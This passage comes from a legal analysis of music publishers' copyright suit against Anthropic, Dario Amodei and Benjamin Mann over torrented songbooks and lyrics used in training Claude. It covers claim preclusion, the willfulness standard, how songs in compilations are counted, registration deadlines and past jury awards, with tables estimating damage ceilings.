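The other defense is claim preclusion, which generally bars a party from suing the same opponent again on the same claim after a final judgment, even on grounds it left out the first time. Courts look mainly at whether the two suits arise from the same facts. The torrenting happened before the publishers first sued, and they tried to add it to that case too late. In *Mpoyo v. Litton Electro-Optical Systems* (2005), the Ninth Circuit barred a second suit over claims that the plaintiff had also tried to add too late to the first. Preclusion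 threatens the training claim less, because it does not usually cover conduct after the first complaint, such as the training of newer models.

Anthropic's earlier arguments make this defense harder. According to the publishers' complaint, it kept torrenting out of the first suit by arguing that the torrenting was entirely unrelated to the claims there and would "fundamentally transform" the case. It would now have to argue that the two suits concern the same facts. In March 2026 it moved partly toward that position. It told Lee that the second suit repeated the "same infringement theories already being litigated", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks Court to Pause Music Publishers' Second Lawsuit* (2026), but it treated the illegal downloads as an addition to those theories. Anthropic also cannot use the defense until the first suit ends in a final judgment, and Lee's published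 schedule for that case has no new trial date yet.

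## Willfulness and the top rate

A finding of willfulness raises the maximum for each song from $30,000 to $150,000. For the 20,517 songs in Exhibit B, the extra $120,000 per song accounts for $2.46 billion of the $3.08 billion maximum. Willfulness therefore affects more of the total than any other issue except the fair use defense.

A jury that finds willfulness may award more but does not have to. In *Sony BMG v. Tenenbaum*, a case against a student who had shared music files, the judge told jurors in her *Jury Instructions* (2009) that they could award any amount from $750 to $150,000 for each recording if the infringement was willful. The jury found that it was willful and awarded $22,500 per song, an amount it could have awarded without that finding.

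Willfulness could also matter if the publishers chose actual damages and Anthropic's profits instead of statutory damages. In *Three Boys Music v. Bolton* (2000), the Ninth Circuit let non-willful infringers subtract income taxes and management fees from the profits they owed. A willful infringer may lose such deductions.

### The Ninth Circuit's test

Jurors in California would probably hear the Ninth Circuit's model instruction *17.39 Copyright—Damages—Willful Infringement*. It requires the copyright owner to prove two things, each as more likely than not: that the defendant infringed, and that the defendant knew its acts infringed or acted with "reckless disregard for, or willful blindness to" the owner's rights. Recklessness means, roughly, going ahead despite an obvious and serious risk of infringing. Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of what one strongly suspects.

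The publishers therefore don't have to prove that anyone at Anthropic believed the copying was illegal. In *Unicolors v. Urban Outfitters* (2017), the clothing retailer had put a fabric pattern on a dress without knowing who owned the pattern. The company kept a large collection of fabric samples for its designers and didn't try to find out whether the patterns it used were copyrighted. The Ninth Circuit held that a jury could find reckless disregard on these facts. It reached a similar result in *Greg Young Publishing v. Zazzle* (2019), about a website that prints images on merchandise. According to Mealey's *9th Circuit Reinstates Full Damage Award in Copyright Case* (2019), the court held that Zazzle's reckless handling of 35 photographs justified the jury's higher award.

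Negligence is not enough to prove willfulness, however. In *Erickson Productions v. Kast* (2019), a photographer sued a businessman over three photographs that a web developer had copied onto his site. The trial judge told jurors they could find willfulness if the defendant "should have known" of the infringement, and they awarded $450,000, the maximum for willful infringement of three works. The Ninth Circuit held that the instruction was wrong, as Lexis Legal News' *9th Circuit Vacates Willful Copyright Infringement Verdict* reported. The court treated "should have known" as a negligence standard, and negligence as less blameworthy than knowledge, recklessness or willful blindness. It threw out the finding and sent the case back for a new decision on willfulness and damages. Without willfulness, the maximum for the three photographs was $90,000.

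In practice, the difference between negligence and recklessness depends on how visible the risk was. Anthropic's staff were probably negligent if they merely failed to notice that a dataset contained protected lyrics, but a jury could find them reckless if they saw the risk and carried on, or made sure nobody checked.

In the Ninth Circuit, a defendant can answer evidence of willfulness by showing both that it believed in good faith that it was not infringing and that the belief was reasonable. In *Peer International v. Pausa Records* (1990), a record company kept using a work after the owner had revoked its license, and the court found the infringement willful. In *Evergreen Safety Council v. RSA Network* (2012), however, the court said that copying after a complaint from the owner is not willful if the defendant still reasonably and honestly believes that it is in the right.

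### The complaint that courts find willfulness too easily

Samuelson and Wheatland point out that the House and Senate committee reports on the 1976 Act both reserved the top tier for "exceptional cases". They argue that courts have since stretched the word "willful" to cover many ordinary infringers, including those who only should have known they were infringing. One of their examples is *Island Software v. Microsoft* (2005), in which the federal appeals court in New York accepted constructive knowledge, meaning what a defendant should have known, as a basis for willfulness.

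Graham (2023), in *Mountainous Awards for Molehill Infringements*, argues that the case law has weakened the two main restraints Congress meant to place on awards, the willfulness requirement and the rule of one award per work. Under the statute, a court that finds willfulness "in its discretion may increase" the award, so the higher maximum was never meant to be automatic.

*Erickson* came ten years after Samuelson and Wheatland's article and resolves part of their objection, at least in California. Anthropic is better off there than it would be under a rule that accepted constructive knowledge. The objection still partly applies to the recklessness test, because a company that copies at great scale will almost always have skipped some check that a jury might think it should have made. But there is a reason to keep the test: if only actual knowledge counted, a company could avoid the top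 rate by deliberately not checking what it was copying.

The critics are more persuasive about a defendant that has a real legal argument and loses than about one that downloads books from a site it knows is a pirate library. The publishers accuse Anthropic of the latter.

### The LibGen and PiLiMi downloads

Concord Music Group and the other publishers allege that Benjamin Mann personally torrented about five million books from LibGen in June 2021, after discussing it with Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and other senior people at Anthropic. They say Anthropic torrented about two million more from Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) in July 2022. About a month before the second download, Anthropic engineers had compared PiLiMi's seven million books with those they already had from LibGen, so that they could take only the ones they lacked.

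Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Judge Alsup described the downloads in two orders in *Bartz*, the book authors' case, and quoted some of the company's internal messages. Other details come from Mann's August 2025 testimony in that case, as the publishers describe it. Other parts are the publishers' conclusions about what people knew.

| Alleged fact | Where it comes from | Bearing on willfulness |
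|---|---|---|
| Anthropic torrented about seven million books from two pirate libraries | Alsup's orders | Proves the copying, and a source that Anthropic could hardly have mistaken for a licensed one |
| Amodei wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog" | Alsup's order on fair use | Suggests a choice of speed over lawful purchase |
| A founder greeted the chance to download from PiLiMi with "just in time!", and an employee replied "zlibrary my beloved" | Messages that Alsup quoted | Shows familiarity with pirate libraries, but little about views of the law |
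| Amodei called LibGen "sketchy" | The publishers' citation of Mann's testimony | Suggests that Amodei saw a risk |
| Anthropic's Archive Team called LibGen a "blatant violation of copyright" | The publishers' citation of Mann's testimony | The most direct evidence of knowledge |
| Amodei and Mann understood that the files were pirated | The publishers' conclusion | Would satisfy most of the test if a jury agreed |

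The Archive Team's description matters most because it concerns copyright specifically. "Sketchy" could refer to the site's legality, its reliability, or the danger of malware, and jurors would need the rest of the conversation to judge. "Slog" is also ambiguous, because negotiating with thousands of publishers is slow even for a company that thinks it has no legal duty to do so. But the publishers pair "slog" with Amodei's acknowledgment that Anthropic had "many places from which" to buy books, and together they make a fairly strong case that the company knew of a lawful route and passed it up.

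Alsup's description of the downloads is damaging to Anthropic. In his June 2025 *Order on Fair Use*, he wrote that Anthropic kept the copies as a permanent, general-purpose resource even after deciding not to use some of them for training. The law firm Goodwin noted in *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) that he repeatedly called the seven million unauthorized copies "pirated". Another firm, Willkie, describes the books in *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026) as "knowingly acquired" from pirate websites. But Alsup left the questions of willfulness and the amount of damages for a trial, and Anthropic and the authors settled before it took place. His account of the facts would presumably not bind a jury in the publishers' case, so the publishers will need the underlying testimony and messages.

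The publishers already have some of that material. In September 2025 a magistrate judge in the first suit ordered Anthropic to give them the text and metadata of its LibGen and PiLiMi datasets, along with unredacted briefs from *Bartz*, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). The metadata should help fill a gap in the evidence of knowledge. Mann downloaded millions of books, and nothing quoted so far shows that he or anyone else was thinking about songbooks. The publishers probably don't need to prove that anyone had particular songs in mind, since Urban Outfitters didn't know whose pattern it was using. But the model instruction on damages refers to "each work willfully infringed", so Anthropic may argue that general unease about a website doesn't show willful infringement of any particular song. The publishers can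 answer that the songbooks usually carried copyright notices and warnings against copying.

Anthropic can also argue that knowing a website is illegal is different from knowing that one's own use of it is illegal. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after Alsup's order, Judge Chhabria rejected the argument that downloading allegedly pirated books defeated Meta's fair use defense, as Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explains. Anthropic can say that if a federal judge could reach that view in 2025, its staff could reasonably have held it in 2021.

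This argument has two weaknesses. First, Meta's defense depended on its use of the books for training, whereas Anthropic denies having trained any commercial Claude model on the books it torrented. The denial helps Anthropic in other ways, but it weakens any claim that its staff believed they had a fair use purpose. Second, the publishers say that Anthropic distributed pieces of each book to strangers while downloading it, and a belief that training is lawful doesn't explain why that distribution would be lawful too. Chhabria left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books while torrenting them.

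Anthropic's later conduct could affect the amount of damages more than the finding of willfulness. It later bought millions of printed books in bulk and scanned them. Alsup wrote that buying a book after pirating it would not remove liability but might affect the statutory damages. The publishers allege that Anthropic buys printed songbooks, so Anthropic could try to show that it eventually paid for some of the same titles. Quoting Alsup's order, the publishers would reply that Anthropic kept the pirated files even after becoming "not so gung ho about" training on them "for legal reasons". That wording is awkward for Anthropic because it shows that people there had considered the legal problem.

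If the publishers prove infringement, a finding that the torrenting was willful seems more likely than not on the evidence so far. Recklessness would be enough, and an internal description of the source as a blatant violation of copyright comes close to proving recklessness.

### Training and the belief in fair use

For evidence about training, Concord Music Group and the other publishers rely mainly on timing. They sued in October 2023 over 499 songs, and Anthropic then trained and released new models, including the three Claude 4.5 models of late 2025 and the two Claude 4.6 models that the publishers added to their claims in April 2026. They say in the complaint that Anthropic "knows that it is using Plaintiffs' works without permission".

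That is probably true, but it doesn't prove willfulness, because any company that relies on fair use is copying without permission. The publishers have to show that Anthropic knew its copying was unlawful or recklessly ignored a serious risk that it was. They told Anthropic in their first lawsuit that they considered the copying unlawful. Under *Evergreen*, Anthropic could continue without infringing willfully if it reasonably and honestly disagreed.

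For much of the period, a company had support for disagreeing. Lee herself wrote in March 2025 that the fair use question "remains unsettled" (Brittain, 2025). In June 2025 Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use, and Chhabria ruled for Meta. Anthropic then released all five of the models the publishers name. It is difficult to call a company reckless for continuing a practice that a federal judge has just held lawful.

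Anthropic copied the training text before it released the models, so the release dates alone don't show whether the copying came after Alsup's ruling. The publishers quote Anthropic's disclosures about its training data, which give July 2025 as the cutoff for web data in Claude Sonnet 4.5, May 2025 for Opus 4.5 and February 2025 for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic therefore probably collected much of the text for these models before Alsup ruled. It can still use his decision as evidence that its view was reasonable, but it cannot say that it relied on the decision when it made those earlier copies, so it must show what it believed at the time.

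Anthropic could have believed that the law was on its side, but it had too many warnings to believe that the question was settled. In February 2025 a federal judge rejected a fair use defense in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a case about training a legal search tool. Chhabria wrote in *Kadrey* that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He also accepted an argument about competing AI-generated text that Alsup rejected, as Fenwick explains, so the two June rulings disagreed on a point that matters for lyrics.

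Even if Lee or a jury rejects the fair use defense, a reasonable belief that the use was fair can still defeat willfulness. Fair use depends on what Anthropic did and how that affected the market, not on what it believed, and a defendant can reasonably be wrong about a doubtful point of law. If Anthropic persuades the jury that its belief was reasonable, the maximum stays at $30,000 per song.

For training, the reasonableness half of the test looks fairly easy for Anthropic to meet, but the good-faith half may be harder. Arguments lawyers make after a lawsuit begins don't show what engineers and executives thought when they copied the lyrics, so Anthropic would need witnesses or documents from the time. Some of that evidence might reveal legal advice, and a company that relies on its lawyers' advice to prove good faith generally has to disclose it to the other side. If Anthropic keeps that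 advice private, it may have to prove its good faith with weaker evidence.

Courts have also found willfulness when defendants claimed fair use. MP3.com bought thousands of CDs and copied them into a database so that customers could stream music they already owned. In 2000, a New York judge rejected its fair use defense, found the infringement willful and announced damages of $25,000 per CD, a potential total of about $118 million for some 4,700 CDs. Samuelson and Wheatland note that there was no evidence of harm to the record companies or profit to MP3.com. The decision does not bind Lee, and MP3.com had no favorable ruling comparable to Alsup's, but the case suggests that a sincere-sounding defense is not always enough to avoid a finding of willfulness. It also fits the critics' complaint that courts find willfulness too loosely, since the judge and chose a rate below today's ordinary maximum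 despite finding the infringement willful.

Willfulness could also depend on where Anthropic got the lyrics. The publishers say that Anthropic's training data included The Pile, which contains Books3, a collection of pirated books. A belief that training on public web pages is fair use may not extend to text from such a collection. The jury might then need to determine the source of each song's lyrics. Anthropic may have obtained the same lyrics from several sources, and because there is one award per song, a single willful infringement of a song would be enough to raise the maximum for that song.

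If any part of the claim over Claude's answers survives, an honest belief that a company may train on lyrics would not cover giving them to users. Anthropic can point to the guardrails it has maintained against lyric outputs. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit overturned a finding of willfulness partly because Zillow had responded appropriately to a complaint about its use of photographs. The photographs' owner had also refused to provide information showing that it held the copyrights, which resembles Anthropic's complaint about the publishers' records in the first suit. But the guardrails only address Claude's output, not the copying in training, which the publishers have been asking Anthropic to stop since 2023.

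### A split verdict

A jury could reasonably decide that Anthropic torrented the songbooks willfully but trained its models in the honest belief that training was fair use. Lee could give the jurors a form with separate questions about torrenting and training. The comment to the Ninth Circuit instruction on statutory damages recommends such a form for the jury's findings on damages.

Suppose the publishers prove infringement of every song on both lists. The 714 torrented songs would each have a maximum of $150,000, or $107.1 million in all. The remaining songs would each have a maximum of $30,000. How many remain depends on the overlap between the lists:

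- If all 714 torrented songs are also on Exhibit B, 19,803 others remain. At $30,000 each they come to $594.1 million, and the total is about $701 million.
- If none of the 714 is on Exhibit B, all 20,517 remain. At $30,000 each they come to $615.5 million, and the total is about $723 million.

A song on both lists gets the higher maximum because its single award covers everything Anthropic did with it, including the willful part.

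The other possible verdicts give these ceilings:

| What the jury finds willful | All 714 also on Exhibit B | None on Exhibit B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $615.5 million | $636.9 million |
| Torrenting only | $701.2 million | $722.6 million |
| Training only | $3.08 billion | $3.10 billion |
| Both | $3.08 billion | $3.18 billion |

The publishers' best evidence of willfulness concerns torrenting, but a finding of willful torrenting alone adds only $85.7 million to the ceiling, whatever the overlap. A finding of willful training adds more than $2.3 billion. To realistically reach $3 billion, the publishers must also persuade a jury that Anthropic's belief in fair use was dishonest or unreasonable.

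The jury could also find that Anthropic willfully infringed only some of the songs on the training list. The publishers gave Anthropic specific notice of 499 songs in the first suit. If those songs are also on Exhibit B and the jury found willful infringement in training only for them, the ceiling would rise by at most about $59.9 million. The notice is weaker evidence of what Anthropic knew about the other 20,000 songs, but it is still relevant because Anthropic's defense does not depend on which song it copied. If its belief in fair use was unreasonable for the 499, it was probably unreasonable for most of the rest.

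### What suing Amodei and Mann adds

A company knows things only through its people, so the publishers would need evidence from Amodei and Mann even if they had sued Anthropic alone. They could have used much of it without suing either man, since courts generally allow employees' statements about their work as evidence against their employer. Mann had already testified in *Bartz* before the publishers brought the second suit.

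Naming the two founders makes their knowledge an issue in its own right. The contributory claim against them requires proof of intent, and a jury that decided Amodei intended his staff to infringe the publishers' copyrights would have little difficulty finding that the company infringed willfully. The publishers have alleged since January that Amodei both approved and directed the torrenting.

The founders' interests could also diverge from each other's and from the company's. Mann might argue in his defense that senior colleagues approved the download, which would be evidence against Anthropic and Amodei. Amodei's lawyers have already filed a separate motion stressing that he copied nothing himself. He defeated the direct torrenting claim in November, possibly with that argument, but the ruling does not keep his remarks about LibGen out of the case, because they are relevant to Anthropic's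 knowledge and to the contributory claim.

The publishers also allege that in 2019 and 2020, when Mann and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, Mann downloaded part of LibGen for training and discussed it with Amodei. They cite Mann's deposition for this too. If the testimony supports them, it would be hard for either founder to claim that he did not understand in 2021 what LibGen was. Anthropic might object that evidence of conduct at another company would prejudice the jury, but courts often admit earlier acts to prove knowledge.

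All of this concerns the 714 songs on Exhibit A. The publishers have not sued either founder over training, and what Mann and Amodei thought of LibGen in 2021 is weak evidence of whether Anthropic honestly believed in 2025 that it could train Claude on lyrics from the web. The publishers may still want one jury to hear both sets of claims, since jurors who think the founders knowingly used a pirate library may be less likely to believe the company about fair use. Anthropic would have good reason to ask Lee for separate trials.

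## What counts as one work: VHT v. Zillow and UMG v. Grande

The $3.08 billion ceiling depends on counting each of the 20,517 songs in Exhibit B as a separate work. Anthropic could try to reduce that count by arguing that all the songs in a songbook make up one work, or by showing that the publishers registered some songs too late to claim statutory damages. The songbook argument mainly affects the 714 torrented songs. Late registration could remove songs from either list.

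### The compilation rule

The songbook argument rests on section 504(c)(1), which provides that "all the parts of a compilation or derivative work constitute one work". The Copyright Act defines a compilation as a work made by collecting existing materials and selecting, coordinating or arranging them so that the result is itself original. Most albums and anthologies qualify. A songbook such as *The Best Songs Ever* almost certainly does too, because an editor chose the songs and put them in order.

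A song in a songbook still has its own copyright, and its publisher can license it alone. The federal appeals courts disagree about whether such a song counts as a separate work or only as part of the book.

What counts as one work can greatly change the total damages. In the *MP3.com* case, which Samuelson and Wheatland describe, the judge awarded $25,000 per CD rather than per song, for a total of about $118 million. If each CD held twelve songs, the same rate per song would have raised the total to $1.41 billion, though the judge would presumably have chosen a lower rate.

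### Zillow: 2,700 photographs, 2,700 awards

VHT is a studio that photographs houses for real estate brokers. Zillow, an online real estate marketplace, displayed thousands of its photographs in a home design section called Digs. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit threw out the finding that Zillow had infringed willfully, but it left open how many works the 2,700 photographs still in dispute counted as. VHT had stored the photographs in a database and registered it with the Copyright Office as a compilation. Zillow argued that VHT could therefore collect only one award, of at most $30,000.

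The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning in *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (McKeown, 2023) that Zillow had infringed the photographs and not the database. VHT licensed its photographs by the image or by the property, and it never published the database. Zillow chose photographs for the rooms they showed and did not copy VHT's selection or arrangement.

McKeown also borrowed an analogy from *Sullivan v. Flora* (2019), a case in another appeals court. If the collection is a quilt, the question is whether a single patch has value when separated from the rest. VHT's photographs had this "independent economic value", which supported counting them individually. But McKeown wrote that the answer ultimately depends on the statutory definition of a compilation, and that neither economic value nor the form of registration settles it.

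McKeown also had a practical reason. An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Alaska Stock* (2014), had let photo agencies register thousands of pictures at once. The Copyright Office then warned that an agency using this method might get only one award for the whole database. McKeown thought the Office had misunderstood the decision, and that such a limit would make the decision "at best an empty gesture and at worst a cruel joke".

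VHT ended up with $800 for each of 2,312 photographs and $200 for each of the 388 that Zillow had infringed innocently. That comes to $1.93 million, about 64 times the most it could have received for a single work if the infringement wasn't willful.

### Grande: songs counted by the album

The major record labels sued Grande Communications, a Texas internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing music over BitTorrent. The jury awarded $46,766,200, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *UMG Recordings v. Grande Communications Networks, LLC*. The trial judge had counted each of the 1,403 recordings as a work, so the award came to about $33,333 per recording. Many of the recordings came from the same albums, and Grande argued on appeal that each album should count only once.

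The Fifth Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed with Grande. The labels had conceded that albums are compilations. The judges reasoned that a court cannot treat all the parts of a compilation as one work and also count each part separately. They found support in the registration certificates, many of which gave the album's title as the title of the work or described the recordings as a collective work. They acknowledged that five other appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, consider independent economic value, but found no basis for that test in the statute. They said owners who thought the result harsh should take their objections to Congress.

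Grande asked the court to reduce the award to $22,066,446 for 662 works. The rate would have stayed at $33,333 per work, so the new count alone would have cut the award by more than half. The court refused because Grande had not proposed that number to the trial judge, and instead ordered a new trial on damages.

The labels asked for a rehearing and, according to Complete Music Update (2024), argued that a work is any copyrightable unit that its owner has "individually commercialised". Labels now offer almost every track as a separate stream or download, so this definition would nearly restore the original count.

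The album question then stopped mattering in the case because the labels lost their finding of liability. On 6 April 2026, the Supreme Court vacated the Fifth Circuit's judgment in *Grande Communications Networks, LLC v. UMG Recordings, Incorporated, et al* (2026) and told the lower court to reconsider in light of *Cox*, the justices' recent decision narrowing contributory liability. In July, Grande asked for judgment in its favor on the basis of *Cox* in its *Letter Brief regarding Impact of Supreme Court's Decision* (2026). The labels replied that they would not pursue the merits further, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, record labels offer to walk away*, and the two sides were left arguing about costs.

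The Supreme Court did not reject the Fifth Circuit's reading of the compilation rule. But a vacated decision no longer binds any court, and the Fifth Circuit has little reason to revisit the question if nobody is seeking damages. The decision never bound Lee, who has to follow *Zillow*. Anthropic can still cite the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, which closely follows the statute's wording, and preserve the argument for the Supreme Court.

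The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, takes a position between the two. It considers how the owner released the music rather than how the infringer copied it. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), it allowed one award per album even though the infringer had sold the songs individually. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), it allowed separate awards for songs that the owners had issued as singles.

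### Ten songs in one book

Suppose a company copies a songbook containing ten songs that belong to one publisher. The publisher has also issued four of them separately as sheet music, and it licenses all ten individually for films and recordings.

| Approach | Awards | Range without willfulness | Maximum if willful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit (*Zillow*): each song has its own value | 10 | $7,500 to $300,000 | $1.5 million |
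| Second Circuit (*MP3tunes*): four separate issues, plus the rest of the book | 5 | $3,750 to $150,000 | $750,000 |
| Fifth Circuit (*Grande*, since vacated): the book is the work | 1 | $750 to $30,000 | $150,000 |

The company's conduct and the publisher's loss are the same in every row. A jury could make up some of the difference by choosing a higher rate per work when there are fewer works, but it could not award more than $150,000 for the whole book if the judge followed *Grande*.

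### The torrented songbooks

Concord Music Group and the other publishers allege that Anthropic torrented "many hundreds" of books containing their songs, many from the sheet music companies Hal Leonard and Alfred Music. They also mention standalone copies of sheet music, which would count as one work each under any approach. The effect of counting by the book depends on how many of the 714 songs in Exhibit A the average book contains, and the complaint does not match each song to a book.

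| Listed songs per book | Awards | Maximum if willful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 714 | $107.1 million |
| 2 | 357 | $53.6 million |
| 10 | 72 | $10.8 million |
| 50 | 15 | $2.3 million |

If the 714 songs are spread over hundreds of books, each book averages only a few songs, and the publishers would lose less than the bottom rows suggest. The table also simplifies the calculation, because popular songs appear in several books, and a court that counted books would have to decide which book each song belonged to.

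In Lee's court, the publishers' argument for 714 awards is the better one. They license songs one at a time for recordings, films and advertisements, and the titles they name from Exhibit A are famous enough that they clearly have value on their own. The publishers also did not assemble most of these books. In *WB Music v. RTV Communication Group* (2006), the Second Circuit allowed thirteen awards for thirteen songs on seven CDs because the infringer, not the owners, had put the songs together. Hal Leonard and Alfred had the publishers' permission to assemble their books, so the comparison is not exact.

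One award per book would also work badly for an anthology. *The Best Songs Ever* contains songs from different publishers, some of whom are presumably not in the suit. The publishers would have to share at most $150,000 for infringement of a book that perhaps none of them owns.

But Anthropic can point to a real difference from *Zillow*. VHT never published its database, and Zillow picked out individual photographs. The music companies sold these songbooks as books, and Anthropic copied them whole, including the selection and order of the songs, so in McKeown's analogy it took the quilt. The publishers can answer that, like VHT, they are not suing over the arrangement of the collection. Anthropic's best examples are probably books devoted to one artist, such as the Elton John collection, where a single publisher may own most of the songs and the book resembles an album.

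If the publishers win on both torrenting and training, this dispute has little effect on the total. A drop from 714 awards to 72 would remove $96.3 million, about 3% of the combined ceiling. The total might not fall at all if the same songs are in Exhibit B and Anthropic also copied them from websites. But if Lee holds that training was fair use, the torrented songs would be almost all that remained, and counting by the book could reduce the maximum award for them from $107.1 million to $10.8 million.

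### Lyrics copied from websites

Lyrics websites usually give each song its own page, and a music video's captions contain the words of one song. If Anthropic collected lyrics from such pages or captions, it copied the songs individually, and there is no songbook or album to treat as the work.

Anthropic could argue that a lyrics website is a compilation, but that is close to the database argument that failed in *Zillow*. Arguing that its own training dataset is the compilation would be no stronger. Under that theory, a company that copied 20,517 songs into one dataset would owe at most $150,000, while a company that copied two songs separately could owe $300,000. *WB Music* also weighs against the theory, because the infringer in that case had assembled the compilation too.

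Anthropic has a somewhat better argument based on how publishers license lyrics. If lyrics websites and AI companies buy access to whole catalogs, the words of one song may have little separate value in those markets. But VHT sometimes licensed its photographs in sets, by property, and still received an award for each photograph. Songs also earn money individually in other markets, such as film.

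The argument about songbooks could come up again for part of Exhibit B, because some of the lyrics may have come from Books3 or from the printed songbooks that Anthropic allegedly scanned. Any song that Anthropic copied only from a book would raise the same question as the songs in Exhibit A. If every song in Exhibit B came from a ten-song book and Lee counted each book as one work, the ceiling would be about $308 million. That is very unlikely, because of *Zillow* and because so many lyrics are on the web, but the possibility gives the publishers a reason to establish where Anthropic found each song.

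### One award despite many copies

In their complaint, the publishers describe each infringement as "a separate and distinct act". This doesn't affect statutory damages, because the limit of one award per song covers every copy, model and upload in the suit. Record labels tested that limit in their case against Lime Group, the company behind the file-sharing program LimeWire. They argued that Lime Group owed a separate award for each user who downloaded a song because it was jointly liable with each of them.

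The labels listed about 11,205 recordings and sought statutory damages on about 9,715 of them, according to the S.D.N.Y.'s *Arista Records LLC et al v. Lime Wire LLC et al* (2011). Claims Journal's *File Sharing Firm Wins Limit on Damages Against Record Companies* (2011) used a round 10,000 works and put the range at $7.5 million to $1.5 billion with one award per recording. Law Journal Newsletters (2011) reported a range of $400 billion to $75 trillion with one award per downloader. The law firm Mallesons found the origin of the $75 trillion unclear. The per-downloader range roughly matches half a billion downloads at $750 to $150,000 each.

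In *Arista Records LLC et al v. Lime Wire LLC et al*, the New York judge, Wood (2011), held that the labels could have only one award per work from Lime Group, regardless of how many users had infringed it. She called the labels' request "absurd". IP In Brief's blog post *Arista Records v. Lime Wire Answers Some Novel Questions re Statutory Damages* (2011) questioned her ruling, noting that an owner can collect separately from infringers who are individually liable. But according to Loeb & Loeb's *Arista Records LLC v. Lime Group LLC* (2011), Wood said that the size of each award could reflect how many people Lime Group had induced to infringe.

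The same issue could arise from Anthropic's torrenting, because the publishers say each pirated work was "likely shared thousands if not tens of thousands of times". If 1,000 people received each song in Exhibit A and each recipient counted separately, the minimum damages would be $535.5 million and the maximum $107.1 billion. Under the rule in *Lime Group*, the maximum is $107.1 million. The publishers could still tell a jury about the uploads to argue for a higher award per work.

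Ninth Circuit decisions also prevent the publishers from multiplying awards by the number of defendants. In *Louis Vuitton v. Akanoc Solutions* (2011), a jury awarded $300,000 against each of several defendants for infringing two copyrights through web hosting. The court held that defendants who were jointly and severally liable owed a single $300,000 award, which the owner could collect in full from any of them, but only once.

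In *Desire v. Manna Textiles* (2021), Manna had copied a fabric design and sold the fabric to clothing manufacturers, who sold garments to retailers. The manufacturers were not all liable for each other's sales, and the jury made several awards totaling $480,000. The Ninth Circuit allowed only one award, because Manna was jointly liable with every other defendant for infringing the same design.

This probably settles the number of awards against Anthropic, Amodei and Mann. Even if a jury found one founder liable only for the LibGen download and the other only for the Pirate Library Mirror download, Anthropic would be jointly liable for both. Under *Desire*, a song that appeared in both downloads would still bring only one award, which the publishers could collect from any liable defendant.

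### Registration before the infringement began

Section 412 requires registration before the infringement starts or within three months of publication, according to JD Supra's *Photo collection*. A publisher that missed this deadline for a song could not recover statutory damages or legal fees for it. The publisher could still claim actual damages and Anthropic's profits, but the song would not count toward the $3 billion.

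Section 411(a) separately requires owners of US works to register before they sue. An owner who sues too early can often register and file again, and in *Zillow* the Ninth Circuit excused VHT's early suit because the law had changed during the case. An owner cannot fix late registration under section 412, because the date the infringement began does not change.

That date is harder to fix when a company keeps copying. In *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), Poof began selling clothes with a copied hang-tag in May 2005. The tag's owner registered it in June, nearly two years after first publishing it, and Poof kept selling the clothes. The Ninth Circuit saw no legally significant difference between the sales before and after registration. It held that the later sales continued the infringement that began in May, so the owner could not recover statutory damages even for those sales.

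Anthropic could apply the same reasoning to Claude. The company began training language models in 2021, and the second suit covers only models it released after the publishers amended their complaint in the first suit. If all of this training is one continuing infringement, a publisher that registered an older song in 2023 was too late to claim statutory damages, even for a model Anthropic trained in 2025. The registration was in time for that model if each model is a new infringement.

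| Hypothetical song | Registered | If training is one infringement since 2021 | If each model is a new infringement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 1971 | 1971 | Eligible | Eligible |
| Published in 2015 | March 2023 | Not eligible | Eligible for models trained after March 2023 |
| Published in June 2025 | August 2025 | Eligible | Eligible |

The publishers allege that Anthropic trains each model from scratch, which would distinguish Anthropic from Poof, a company that kept selling the same goods. But the publishers also call the infringement "ongoing" and "continued" in the complaint, and Anthropic would cite those words. It could add that it copies the same kinds of text for the same purpose each time. The Ninth Circuit has not decided how *Derek Andrew* applies to successive AI models, and either answer seems possible.

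It would help the publishers if the later copying was of a different kind. If Anthropic torrented a songbook before a publisher registered one of the songs in it, and later took the lyrics from a website for training, Lee might well treat the training as a new infringement. For the torrenting claim, the relevant dates are June 2021 and July 2022, so any older song registered after the download would be ineligible on that claim.

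The complaint alleges that every song on both lists is registered, but the paragraph making that claim gives no dates. Most famous older songs were probably registered in time, since publishers had decades to register them before Anthropic existed. Gaps are more likely among obscure and foreign songs. The plaintiffs include British and Swedish companies, and owners of foreign works can sue in the United States without registering, so they may have had less reason to register early. They still need timely registration to claim statutory damages.

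## What juries have awarded per song, and what courts let stand

Even if all 20,517 songs count and the publishers prove willful infringement, a jury still has to choose an amount for each song. Three American music cases show how jurors have chosen. Record labels sued Jammie Thomas-Rasset and Joel Tenenbaum for sharing songs online without permission. Labels and music publishers sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, for failing to stop its customers from doing the same. Jurors found willful infringement in all three cases, but none of their five awards reached the maximum.

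The table applies each jury's rate to the 20,517 songs in Exhibit B.

| Case and year of verdict | Works | Award | Rate per work | Same rate for 20,517 songs | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomas-Rasset*, 2007 | 24 | $222,000 | $9,250 | $189.8 million | The judge ordered a new trial, but an appeals court granted this amount in 2012 |
| *Thomas-Rasset*, 2009 | 24 | $1.92 million | $80,000 | $1.64 billion | The judge cut it, and the labels chose another trial |
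| *Thomas-Rasset*, 2010 | 24 | $1.5 million | $62,500 | $1.28 billion | The judge cut it, and the labels did not ask for it back |
| *Tenenbaum*, 2009 | 30 | $675,000 | $22,500 | $461.6 million | An appeals court upheld it in 2013 |
| *Cox*, 2019 | 10,017 | $1 billion | $99,830 | $2.05 billion | An appeals court threw out the damages in 2024, and the Supreme Court rejected liability in 2026 |

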